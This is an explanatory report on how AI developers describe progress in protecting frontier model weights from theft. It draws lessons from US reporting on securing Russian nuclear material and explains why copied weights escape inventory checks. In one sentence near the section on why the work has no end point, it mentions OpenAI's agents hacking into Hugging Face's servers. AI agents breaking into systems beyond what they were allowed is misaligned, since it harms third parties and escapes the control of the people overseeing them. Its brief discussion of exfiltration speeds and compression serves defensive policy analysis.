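# Reporting progress on protecting frontier AI model weights from theft

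## What it means to say that model weights are secured

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their strongest models private and let customers use the models over the internet. Weight theft means copying a model's weights without permission to a place its developer does not control.

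Since 2023, several developers have published policies that commit them to stronger protection as their models grow more capable, and legislators have started to ask how much progress they have made. Legislators learn very little from an answer such as "our weights are secured" unless the developer also specifies which weights are secured, against whom, by what means, on what evidence and as of what date.

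### What a thief gains, and who might try

A trained model is cheap to run compared with the cost of training it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that rate, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief would need the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) as well as the weights, but RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

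Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons, and monitor their own servers for misuse. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and can run it where the developer cannot monitor it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said of published weights in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the safeguards "can be bypassed" and are "effectively meaningless", and the same is true of stolen weights. The developer also cannot recall the copies once they have spread.

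The people who might try to steal model weights vary widely in skill and money. RAND sorts them into five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Criminal groups and insiders fall in the middle. Insiders are people with legitimate access, such as employees or contractors, who might steal weights or help someone else steal them.

One person can belong to more than one group. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material about chips, networking hardware and data-centre software while employed there, and intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. The department's account doesn't mention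 weights, so the case is evidence about insiders at AI companies and only indirectly about weight theft.

The public evidence on whether model weights can be protected from states is mostly expert opinion. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that the United States could not safeguard its model weights if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) decided to steal them. The remark appears in *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. One sentence of testimony is weak support for such a broad claim. Bengio and colleagues make a similar but more cautious claim, that research indicates AI data centres "may be unable to withstand" the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

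### What the bare claim leaves out

A developer rarely has only one copy of a model. RAND considers five environments where weights need protection: training, research, the company's own internal use, the service offered to the public, and installations where another organisation runs the model. It lists less secure extra copies as one way attackers could get the weights. If a company guarded its main copy very well while researchers experimented with another copy on a less secure server, "the weights are secured" would be true only of the main copy.

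Weights are only one of the things worth stealing. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine how to protect the techniques that make models better, which are held in code, documents and people's heads. They point out that a company could reasonably choose strong protection for its weights and much weaker protection for these techniques. Their framework sets out what an organisation would need to do if it wanted to secure asset X against an adversary with capability Y. Read this way, "secured" means that a particular asset is protected against a particular attacker, and a claim that names neither has no definite meaning.

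A security claim's attacker scope specifies which attackers the claim covers and which it leaves out. Scope matters because the same defences work much better against some attackers than others. RAND's experts estimated that an amateur would have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have a more than 80 percent chance, according to the study's press release (RAND, 2024). Scope can also exclude attackers a reader would assume it includes. RAND defined five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker, but the second level leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

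A control is a specific protective measure, such as two-person approval for access to weights. The developer also has to say which controls it relies on, because there are many separate routes to the weights. RAND counted 38, in nine categories, including password guessing, bribery, tampered equipment and military takeover. Strong protection against one category does not imply strong protection against the others. For example, good encryption does little to stop a bribed employee whose job includes access to the decrypted weights.

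A developer that says it has finished also needs a completion criterion, the stated condition under which a security goal counts as met. The criterion could be that every control on the developer's list is in place, or that a skilled outside team spent three months trying to copy the weights and failed. A company could meet one of these criteria while failing the other, so readers need to know which one it used to understand what it has finished.

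### Four kinds of progress measure

Effort is the easiest thing to report. A company might announce that it doubled its security budget and hired forty engineers. These figures measure inputs, and a company can spend heavily on the wrong things. They are still useful in the early years of a programme. Bengio and colleagues expect some of the necessary work, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities, to take years, and during that time spending may be the only figure that changes.

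A coverage measure counts the controls a developer has installed, the buildings it has upgraded or the staff it has vetted. "Eleven of our twelve data centres now require hardware security keys" is a coverage figure. An auditor can check it, and it shows where work remains. But the figure can be no better than the list of things someone decided to install, and it counts a control whether or not it works.

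A developer can check whether its controls work by running a performance test, in which people acting as attackers try to defeat them. It might then report, "An outside team had six weeks and an ordinary employee's laptop, and did not reach the weights." How reassuring this result is depends on the team, because a weak team with a small budget can fail even when the protections are poor. For its third security level, RAND asks for an elite external team with substantial funding, access to design and code, and a remit that includes insider threats.

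There is no agreed standard for the strongest tests. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field most needs. Specifications for top-tier tests ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits, a conflict of interest the paper discloses. The ranking came from the experts' scores, which reduces this concern somewhat, but Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop.

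Outcome measures count thefts, the outcome everyone ultimately cares about. An example is "We know of no theft of our weights in 2026." Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft anywhere in the industry as of December 2025. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, had already counted one known case, "and arguably two", in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly. The two counts are compatible if a leak is not a theft, so even a count of zero depends on how theft is defined.

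A more serious problem with outcome measures is that they count only the thefts somebody noticed. A thief copies the weights, so nothing goes missing. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent intruders stay undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company with poor detection would therefore report zero known thefts, just as a well-defended company would.

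OpenAI gave a fairly careful outcome statement in October 2026, after the FBI arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The company said, in CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, that "at this time" it had "no indications" of this individual improperly accessing or taking model weights, source code or customer data. The statement specifies the assets, the person and the date, but it doesn't cover anyone else or describe how hard the company looked. OpenAI added that its security programme "is designed to protect against" insiders, cybercriminals and nation states. This identifies the attackers the programme is meant to stop, but not whether it has stopped them.

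### One developer, three true statements

Suppose a developer has planned 100 controls. Ninety address criminals who attack from outside, and all ninety are in place. The other ten address insiders, and none of those is in place yet. The developer left state attackers out of scope, so it chose no controls with them in mind. Nobody has run a performance test. The developer could truthfully report its progress in at least three ways.

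Suppose a developer has installed 90 of the 100 controls in its plan and reports "90% complete". A reader will probably take this to mean that the weights are nearly safe. The figure does not show that the ten missing controls are all of the plan's insider protection, or that the plan ignores states. It also does not measure the chance of a theft, since a thief needs only one open route. Changing the plan can change the percentage even when no new controls are installed. If the developer adds 50 controls to protect against states, completion falls to 90 of 150, or 60%. If it instead drops the ten insider controls, completion rises to 100%.

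A developer can report "complete against criminals", which is true if "complete" means that every control assigned to outside criminals is in place. This wording is an improvement because it partly shows which attackers are covered. But a reader who has not seen the plan will not think of the insiders and states left out, and may well take "complete" to mean that the defences have withstood an attack. The assignment of controls to attackers is also doubtful, because criminals steal employees' passwords and pose as employees, and the ten insider controls are not in place.

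The developer's third option is to report "untested". This is the most candid of the three about evidence but the least informative about everything else, since a company with ninety working controls and a company with none could both report it. A developer that reports "untested" may also look worse than a rival that passed an undemanding test, which gives it a reason to avoid the word.

A company could give a fuller report in two or three sentences: as of 1 June, all ninety controls against outside criminals are in place on every copy of the model, the ten against insiders are due by December, the plan does not cover states, and no one has yet tried to break in. None of this would help a thief much, except perhaps the admission that the insider controls are unfinished, which a cautious company might share with its board and government but not the public.

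### Why the work has no natural end point

Suppose the same developer installs the last ten controls and passes a demanding test. The result applies to the attackers, systems and copies of the weights that existed on the day of the test, and all of these change.

RAND's experts scored how feasible the attacks were in 2024, and RAND warned that some scores might shift substantially. States develop attack tools once and reuse them, so an operation that looks too expensive to worry about may cost them little. Gekker and colleagues note that AI also helps attackers find weaknesses and work at larger scale, and CBS News refers to a case in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

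A developer's own growth can make a true statement about its security out of date, even if no one attacks. Suppose it says in June that every copy of the weights is protected, then puts a copy in a new data centre in September. The statement is out of date until the controls are installed there. New staff, new software and each new model have the same effect on a smaller scale. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, said in RAND's press release that security in a field moving this fast "is never perfect" and needs continuous vigilance. A developer can still meet a completion criterion, but it has to date its claim and say what would make it check again.

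### Who depends on the reports

A company's board decides how much to spend on security and whether to go ahead with a model that has less protection than the company's own policy requires. Directors who hear only "90% complete" may approve a release they would have delayed had they known about the insiders. Governments have an interest because a stolen model could strengthen a rival state. They also hold classified intelligence about attackers that companies lack, and they can use it better if they know where the weak points are. The public would bear part of the harm from a stolen model and cannot inspect the defences.

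RAND similarly argues that when the consequences of a company's security reach far beyond the company, an idiosyncratic view held by its security team can do equally widespread damage, so outsiders need a shared understanding of how security measures translate into actual security. RAND also accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish everything they know about their own defences. Any public report will therefore be a summary, and readers will have to rely heavily on its wording.

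In April 2026, American senators sought more detail than summaries provide. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they sent identical letters to the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letters asked how each firm vets people in privileged roles, how many Chinese nationals have direct or indirect privileged access to weights, and how that number has changed. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), they also asked whether the firms can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they have policies for notifying the government of threats. A company can answer the question about vetting with a policy document and the one about access with a number. The question about preventing theft by a state concerns performance, so a serious answer would need a test result or an admission that the company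 has none.

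## How governments reported nuclear material as secured

The United States was reporting progress on protecting nuclear material from theft long before any AI company reported progress on protecting model weights. Russia inherited an estimated 600 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium from the Soviet Union, and a bomb needs as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Soviet sites had relied on watching their workers closely and punishing them severely, and the collapse of the Soviet state exposed large gaps in that system. From 1993, the US Energy Department helped Russia and its neighbours close those gaps by paying for doors, sensors and inventory systems, and it reported to Congress on how much of the work was done.

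According to *Securing the Bomb 2010*, a Harvard report (Bunn, 2010), 210 buildings had been upgraded by the end of September 2009. Roughly 250 buildings in the region held material that could be used in a bomb, so about 84 percent had better protection. The programme planned to upgrade only 229 of them by 2012, and measured against that target it was 92 percent finished. To judge how safe the material was, a reader would also need to know what the department installed in a building before counting it as upgraded, and whether the equipment still worked.

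### Rapid and comprehensive upgrades

The Energy Department upgraded most buildings in two stages. Rapid upgrades took six to twelve months. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, and sealed the containers. The site also adopted a two-person rule so that nobody handled the material alone. Comprehensive upgrades usually followed over the next 18 to 24 months. They added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerised material accounting, which tracked measured quantities so that missing material would show up in the records. Buildings with less dangerous material might need only the first stage.

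Bricks and locks slow down outsiders but not employees with passes, and most of the measures against insiders came in the comprehensive stage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the effort in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that ran the programme, told the auditors that insider theft was the greatest threat it faced in Russia. Yet the department counted a building as "secured" after rapid upgrades alone, even when it planned comprehensive ones. GAO called the resulting count of secured buildings potentially misleading and argued that the department should not call a building secure until it had finished all the upgrades planned for it.

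The department agreed that its measure "may be confusing" and said it was already changing it. It also defended the first stage, arguing that the two-person rule and a quick baseline inventory reduce the risk from insiders, and that comprehensive work was already under way in every building GAO had questioned. These are good reasons to think the buildings were safer than before, but weaker reasons to call them secured, since the department's own officials had told GAO that rapid upgrades fell short of its risk-reduction goals for most buildings.

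### One year, several percentages

At the end of September 2006, the department reported that it had secured 175 of the 210 buildings it planned to upgrade. GAO found that 51 of the 175, all in the weapons complex run by Rosatom, Russia's atomic energy agency, still lacked some planned upgrades. An NNSA fact sheet projected progress to the same date by site, meaning a complex that may contain many buildings. Together these sources give at least five measures of how far the work had progressed.

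| What counts as progress | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings with at least rapid upgrades | 175 of 210 | 83% |
| Buildings with every planned upgrade | 124 of 210 | 59% |
| Buildings in the weapons complex with every planned upgrade | 41 of 124 | 33% |
| Sites with completed upgrades (projection) | about 42 of 51 | 83% |
| Tonnes of material in "secured" buildings | about 300 of 600 | 50% |

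The completion rate is higher for sites than for buildings because the unfinished work was concentrated. Of the 86 buildings that still needed work, 83 were in the weapons complex. If NNSA called a site "completed" only when it had every planned upgrade, then many small sites were finished and a few very large ones were not, and each counted as one site regardless of size.

The tonnage figure is lower because the department's plan left out two sites where Russia assembled and dismantled its warheads. Rosatom refused to let Americans work there. The department believed that the two sites held hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material in many buildings, none of which was among the 210. It could therefore have finished its whole plan and reported 100 percent of buildings as secured while hundreds of tonnes were protected only by whatever measures Rosatom had chosen. Even the 50 percent figure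 is too high, because it includes the material in the 51 buildings where the work was unfinished.

At some weapons sites, the department counted individual storage or handling areas inside one large building as separate buildings. It argued that securing such an area took about as much work as securing a small building. The count is therefore a fair measure of effort but is less useful for judging how many places a thief could try.

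### Changing the measure and the target

The department reported the percentage of material secured until February 2006, when it switched to the number of buildings. At the end of that fiscal year, it was about halfway to its goal by the old measure and five-sixths of the way by the new one. Officials later told GAO, according to its *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), that the programme could not develop a more refined measure because Russia would not disclose how much material each building held. That was a real obstacle, and GAO recorded no other motive. But anyone who compared the old and new figures without noticing the change of unit would have thought progress had jumped when it had not.

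The department then changed its definition too, and from fiscal year 2009 it counted only buildings with completed upgrades, as GAO had urged. This was an improvement, but it meant the headline number could no longer be compared with earlier years. That number rose by 35, from 175 in 2006 to Bunn's 210 in 2009, while the number of buildings with all their upgrades rose by 86, from 124 to 210. The looser definition had inflated the 2006 number, so the rise of 35 left out more than half of the work done over the next three years.

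In 2007 the department planned to finish 210 buildings by the end of 2008, but by the time Bunn reported 210 finished buildings, the plan had grown to 229. GAO's 2010 count of 195 out of 214 buildings in Russia, plus the 15 in other countries that it listed in 2007, gives the same totals. Expanding the plan lowered the percentage of buildings finished but improved security.

A smaller change the following year is harder to defend. In its budget request for fiscal 2010, the department gave Congress a target of 218 buildings. In its performance report for that year, it listed both the target and the result as 213 and recorded the target as met. GAO found the same thing in three other nonproliferation measures, including a count of research reactors converted from highly enriched fuel or shut down, where the target had dropped from 73 to 71 and the result was 72. Officials explained that they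 set targets long before the year begins and may adjust them once they know how much money Congress has provided. Some targets had also gone up. GAO did not object to every adjustment, but it pointed out that the performance report did not explain the changes, so a reader who had only that report could not know that the department had missed its original target.

### Whether the upgrades lasted

In 1998 the department finished upgrading one Russian facility, which met the programme's completion criterion. Russia kept the Americans out from 1999 through 2002, and when they returned they found the equipment in severe disrepair. The programme's record of completed work had not changed in the meantime. Repairs cost about $800,000. Officials told GAO that they had made no specific plans for maintaining the system after handing it over.

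A cumulative count can't show this, because it never goes down. In its 2011 review, GAO criticised the department for leaving buildings in the "completed" total after deciding that they needed further upgrades. NNSA officials answered that subtracting them would be impractical and might confuse outsiders who knew the programme. Their answer has some merit, because a building that gets a second round of improvements is probably better protected than one that gets none, and it would be odd for the extra work to lower the published total. But the officials could also have reported how many of the completed buildings had since been found to have a problem.

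GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2010) describes NNSA going back to 15 Russian Navy warhead sites to fix weaknesses that were unknown at the time of the first upgrades. At the sites holding nuclear material, NNSA was planning to replace obsolete or broken equipment. In 2005, after terrorist attacks in Russia, the Department of Energy had also begun to study what would happen if it assumed a larger group of attackers.

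Congress wanted Russia to be able to keep the systems running by itself from January 2013, and the department tried to measure whether it could. The department's guidelines named seven elements, among them trained staff, a maintenance budget and regular performance testing. But the only measure it published was the number of security regulations under development in Russia and other former Soviet states. This count did not show whether sites followed the regulations, and officials acknowledged to GAO that it was unclear how well facilities were applying them. They added that the White House budget office allowed them only one published measure for this work, and that they kept a broader set for internal use. If so, the department had more informative measures than the one it showed Congress and the public.

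GAO's own evidence was limited because Rosatom refused to admit GAO auditors in 2006. The auditors visited four sites outside Rosatom's control and relied on American officials and documents for the weapons complex. At three of four civilian institutes, staff worried about paying for maintenance once American money stopped. Rosatom had also turned down a camera system that would have let Russian officials check that guards were at their posts and following procedures. The US Department of Energy had already bought the equipment and was paying to store 367 cameras.

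By 2010 GAO thought the work would probably miss its 2013 deadline and might last until 2018. According to the trade publication HSToday, cooperation ended in late 2014 with some of the planned upgrades unfinished, although Russian sites had generally become better at sustaining their systems. The site visits Americans had used to check the equipment also ended.

### The promise to secure everything in four years

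In Prague in April 2009, President Obama promised an international effort to "secure all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four years" (Nikitin 2011, *Securing Nuclear Materials*). The UN Security Council endorsed the effort that September, and 47 countries endorsed it at a summit in Washington in April 2010. The new goal covered all vulnerable material and had a deadline, but unlike the Russian programme, which had a list of buildings, it had no public list of places. It also had no stated condition for calling a place secure.

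When GAO looked for the missing details in 2010, it found that the government's strategy was a seven-page document that did not identify the vulnerable sites, assign them to agencies, or give timelines and costs. Officials at the National Security Council, which coordinated the effort, told GAO that a single detailed plan could take years to write. They had used classified information to list the most vulnerable sites, but GAO did not obtain the list. The strategy referred to guidelines from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for when a site would count as secure. But the officials told GAO that lasting security required much more than upgrades of the kind in those guidelines, and GAO concluded that the criteria for calling a site secure "remain vague".

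The same officials described the four-year goal as a "forcing function", a way to speed up existing programmes, make agencies work together and get other governments to take responsibility. They did not regard four years as a firm deadline, or think the purpose was to reach a specific level of security by a specific date. This is a respectable use for a goal, and a vague goal may work better than a precise one, because governments that would never accept a list of their weak sites can still sign up to it. Most people, however, would take the president's sentence to mean something very different. GAO thought the objective was worthwhile but the goal seemed unrealistic.

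Bunn called "vulnerable" an unfortunate choice of word because no clear line separates vulnerable material from the rest, and because many countries responded by denying that theirs was vulnerable. At the 2010 summit, the Russian government declared that it had no vulnerable nuclear material or facilities. If each country decides for itself what is vulnerable, it can meet the goal simply by declaring that none of its material is.

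The Energy Department set four narrower goals for its own share of the work and had met two of them by December 2013, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015). It removed or disposed of over 400 kilograms more highly enriched uranium and plutonium than its goal of 1,201 kilograms. It also exceeded its goal for diluting highly enriched uranium with other uranium (downblending). GAO found that the department missed the other two goals, improving physical protection at 32 buildings rather than the planned 43 and converting 23 foreign reactors to safer fuel rather than the planned 34. Officials blamed lack of access to key sites and delays in developing replacement fuel.

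These results measure the department's performance much better than they measure the security of the world's nuclear material. Other governments controlled most of the material, and the department could have met all four goals without showing whether the president's goal had been reached.

### A definition of success

The administration had not publicly defined its goal, so three Harvard researchers, Bunn, Harrell and Malin (2012), proposed a definition in *Progress on Securing Nuclear Weapons and Materials*. Under their definition, the goal is met when all stocks of nuclear weapons, plutonium and highly enriched uranium are "effectively and lastingly protected" against threats that terrorists have shown they can pose.

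They defined "all" to include civilian as well as military stocks, and stocks in rich countries such as Belgium, Japan and the United States as well as in Russia and Pakistan. "Effectively" means that the risk of theft is low given the attackers a site is likely to face. In every country, those attackers include at least one well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed and trained outsiders who can split into more than one team, and the insider and outsiders working together. A country with more dangerous enemies must protect against more than this, so a system that would be adequate in Canada might leave a high risk of theft in Pakistan. "Lastingly" means that there is reason to expect the protection to continue for years, such as enforced regulations and money to comply with them.

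This is a much better completion criterion than the original sentence, mainly because it names the attackers. Bunn and colleagues concede, however, that observers may disagree about what counts as "low risk". They also offer an easier standard, under which the effort succeeds if the worst-protected stocks at the end are at much lower risk than the worst-protected stocks at the start. A government could meet the easier standard and still fall far short of the harder one, so it would have to say which one it was claiming to have met.

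Bunn and colleagues considered four ways to assess progress. One is to score countries against standard benchmarks. Another is to check whether countries have kept their promises, and by February 2012 governments had kept roughly 80 percent of those they made at the 2010 summit. But each government picks its own promises, and keeping an easy one may reduce the risk very little. A third is to calculate how much the overall risk of theft has fallen, but Bunn and colleagues rejected this because neither public nor classified data would support the calculation.

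Their own method was to list the steps that would reduce the risk most, judge how far each had gone, and separately judge how much risk remained and whether it was rising. Pakistan shows why progress and risk need separate ratings. It guarded its small stockpile heavily and had taken major steps to improve security, but the details were secret and the country contained both al-Qaeda's leaders and a violent insurgency. The researchers rated its progress "unknown", the remaining risk "high" and the trend "worsening". Pakistan could have added more fences every year while the danger grew. The method relies on expert judgment from limited public information, so two careful teams might reach different ratings and have no simple way to settle the difference.

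They considered the four-year effort a major success in one sense, because many of the highest-risk stocks had been eliminated or were getting much better protection. But at the current pace, nobody would be able to say after four years that all stocks had effective and lasting security. Accounting for material, which matters most against insiders, was likely to improve more slowly than physical security such as guards and gates. They also noted that four years from April 2009 would end in early 2013, but the administration had by then moved the deadline to December.

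### Rules on paper and the break-in at Y-12

The NTI Nuclear Materials Security Index is a well-known example of the benchmark approach. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, published it in January 2012 with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. The index rates countries numerically on nuclear security and related factors. Its method is public and the same for every country, and readers can use its website to see how a change in one indicator would alter a country's rank. This makes it useful for pressing a government to pass a missing law, since the government can see how the law would improve its rank.

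Countries don't publish how well their guards perform, so the index relies on information an outsider can look up. Many of its indicators record only whether a certain kind of rule exists. Bunn and colleagues point out that these indicators don't measure how effective security is in practice. They had no obvious reason to criticize the index, since NTI had helped fund their paper and had commissioned Bunn's report in 2010.

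A break-in in the United States six months after the index appeared illustrates the difference. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the building where the country stores much of its highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the outer wall, splashed it with blood and hammered at it. The Energy Department's inspector general found that a camera that should have helped guards see them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

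Y-12 would have scored very well on any coverage measure. It had fences with sensors, cameras, armed guards and a purpose-built storehouse, and it operated under strict federal rules. Bunn wrote in 2010 that the department had drastically strengthened its security requirements since the September 2001 attacks, especially against outsiders. In the same table, he noted that recent incidents suggested a continuing problem with security culture, meaning whether staff take security seriously from day to day. He also quoted Eugene Habiger, a general who had been the department's security chief, as saying that "good security is 20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture".

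The break-in shows that detection and response failed. It does not prove that a thief could have left with uranium, because the activists did not get inside the building and weren't trying to steal anything. But the three had no inside help and no special equipment, so their getting this far is much stronger evidence about the site's security than a failed attempt would have been.

### The case for counting buildings

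Despite these faults, officials had good reasons to report simple counts. Russia's secrecy prevented them from reporting tonnes of material, and the budget office wanted few published measures. Where Russia allowed visits, a visitor could check whether a building had its cameras and alarms. It was also easier to budget for a number of buildings than for "lower risk". In 2007 the department expected to spend about $98 million to finish its planned work at 210 buildings, and a member of Congress could understand what that money would buy and later ask whether the work had been done.

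The best evidence for this case is GAO's criticism of the counts. Its auditors could show that 51 of the 175 buildings were unfinished because the department had recorded which upgrades each building had received. They could identify the change from 218 to 213 because both numbers were in published documents. They could not do the same for "all vulnerable nuclear material", which came with no figures to compare.

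A measure that influences budgets encourages spending on whatever it counts. The department counted a building as secured after rapid upgrades, so it received credit for the first six to twelve months of work and none for the next two years, when most of the protection against insiders was added. A manager who cared only about the reported count would have moved on to the next building after the rapid upgrades. GAO's reviews show no sign that managers did so, and the department replied in 2007 that comprehensive work usually began before the rapid stage ended. Still, counting buildings where all upgrades are complete gives managers a better incentive and is just as easy to check.

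Bunn suggested two further measures for the four-year effort. One was the fraction of the world's sites from which governments had removed all the weapons-usable material. This measure has an unusually clear end point, because a building with none of the material left needs no guards against its theft. However, it depends on there being something to remove and may not suit model weights. Removal was also hard to achieve. Under a programme that began in 1999, NNSA expected to empty 50 Russian buildings and five whole sites by 2010, but it emptied only 25 buildings and one site. The other measure was the fraction of sites that had demonstrated that their security worked against a broad range of insiders and outsiders. In Russia, that would have meant asking Rosatom to prove that security worked at sites where it had already refused to install the cameras.

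## Why weights cannot be accounted for like nuclear material

The upgrades that the United States paid for at Russian sites included computerised material accounting. Fences and guards make theft harder, while accounting helps the owner find out whether material has been stolen and how much. A developer can build the equivalent of fences around its model weights, but it can't discover a theft by checking that the weights are still there, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

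### How the nuclear books work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, describes the procedure in *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*. The operator starts with the amount it measured at the last stocktaking, adds everything that has arrived since and subtracts everything that has left. This gives the amount that should be on site. Staff then count and measure what is actually there, and the gap between the two figures is the inventory difference:

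*inventory difference = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock*

Most other countries call this figure "material unaccounted for", which the US Department of Energy defines with the same equation in its glossary.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 60. It should now hold 480 kilograms. Staff measure 478.5, so the inventory difference is 1.5 kilograms.

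How alarming this difference is depends on the plant. A storehouse that holds only sealed, numbered containers should have a difference of exactly zero, and the NRC treats anything else as a serious problem. A plant that processes material will rarely get zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material stays in the equipment. Its operator therefore calculates a standard error, an estimate of how large a difference measurement errors alone would typically produce. For the most sensitive material, the NRC requires the operator to investigate a difference of at least three standard errors and at least 200 grams of plutonium, and the operator may have to count everything again. If the standard error in the example is 0.6 kilograms, the threshold is 1.8 kilograms, and the missing 1.5 kilograms falls below it. If a major difference stays unexplained, the operator has to shut the plant,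 clean it out and remeasure.

A theft of the 1.5 kilograms would look the same as ordinary measurement error. The NRC warns that even a difference of zero is not evidence that nothing was stolen, and it wants operators to combine accounting with other ways of detecting theft. Still, a large enough theft will change the difference, even if nobody saw the thief.

### Why the same books fail for weights

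*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for licensing advanced AI, describes a model's weights as stored in "what amounts to a single computer file". Suppose a developer keeps a careful register of these files. It has five copies at the start of June, makes two more and deletes one, so it should have six, and staff count six. The staff would still have counted six if someone had sent a copy to a server abroad that month. They could compare every file with the original, bit by bit, and find no discrepancy. More accurate measurement would help the plutonium plant, but it would not help the developer detect the theft, because its count is already exact.

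The register of copies is still worth keeping. Checking it might reveal an unrecorded copy that a researcher left on a test server, or a missing disk. But it only covers copies on the developer's own premises, so it would not include a copy that a thief holds elsewhere.

A developer can try to detect the act of copying, which may show up in access logs or network traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how governments could monitor every running copy of a model. One approach it describes as promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and then monitor the data centre closely. This plan is reasonable, but it includes no later check that would reveal a theft missed at the time. A stocktaking may reveal that plutonium was stolen months earlier, but counting files won't reveal that weights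 were copied, because the original files are still there.

Stolen weights are also harder to trace and recover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts nuclear material, which emits radiation that inspectors can detect at borders, with weights, which a thief can copy and distribute without comparable physical constraints. The owner of stolen plutonium can weigh what police recover to check whether any is missing, but nobody can tell from a thief's seized server whether another copy exists elsewhere. A developer could truthfully report that it had closed the route a thief used, but it could not show that it had recovered every copy.

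### Counting protected copies

If a government protects 80 percent of its plutonium, a thief who breaks into the unprotected buildings can take at most the other 20 percent. That may be enough for several bombs, so the percentage protected is a poor measure of nuclear risk. It is a worse measure for weights, because a thief who steals one full copy has the whole model. *Certified Safe* describes access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself.

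Securing 80 percent of the copies of a model's weights can provide well under 80 percent of the protection that securing all of them would. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief has a 20 percent chance per year of stealing any given unprotected copy and a 1 percent chance of stealing any given protected one, and that the attempts are independent. With eight protected copies and two unprotected ones, the chance that all ten survive the year is 0.99⁸ × 0.8², or about 59 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 41 percent.

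| Copies | Protected | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 89% |
| 10 | 8 | 41% |
| 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 2% |

Protecting the first eight copies cuts the risk by a little more than half. Protecting the last two cuts it from 41 percent to 10, and getting rid of eight copies altogether cuts it to 2. In practice, the 80 percent figure probably overstates progress even more, because thieves don't choose their targets at random. A thief who knows which copies are unprotected will go for those, so protecting the other eight will have made little difference. It would be more informative for a developer to report how many full copies lack the protections, with a target of zero.

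### How long a copy takes to leave

Size gives the defender some help. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), at two bytes each, takes up two trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. Dividing the size by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to move it:

- At 1 gigabyte a second, 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.
- At 10 megabytes a second, 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.
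- At 100 kilobytes a second, 20 million seconds, or about 231 days.

Compression shortens these times, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) show in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

A team that reviews its logs weekly would usually be too late to stop a theft at either of the first two speeds, but would have more than thirty chances to notice one at the third. A developer can therefore gain time by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights, and can report the limit as a number that an auditor could check. The limit can't be zero on servers that answer customers, because the answers have to get out. It also doesn't protect copies on other servers or stop an insider from carrying a storage device out of the building.

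### What "no theft is known" is worth

If an inventory can't reveal a theft, a developer's report of no known theft is only informative to the extent that the developer would have noticed one. A simple probability calculation can show how much the report should reassure a reader. All the inputs here are invented.

Suppose thieves have stolen the weights of 200 out of 1,000 similar developers, and each victim has a 30 percent chance of both finding the theft and disclosing it. Then 60 victims would announce a theft and 140 would say nothing. The 800 developers that lost nothing would also say nothing, so 140 of the 940 silent developers would be victims. The absence of a reported theft therefore lowers the estimated chance that a developer's weights were stolen only from 20 percent to about 15 percent.

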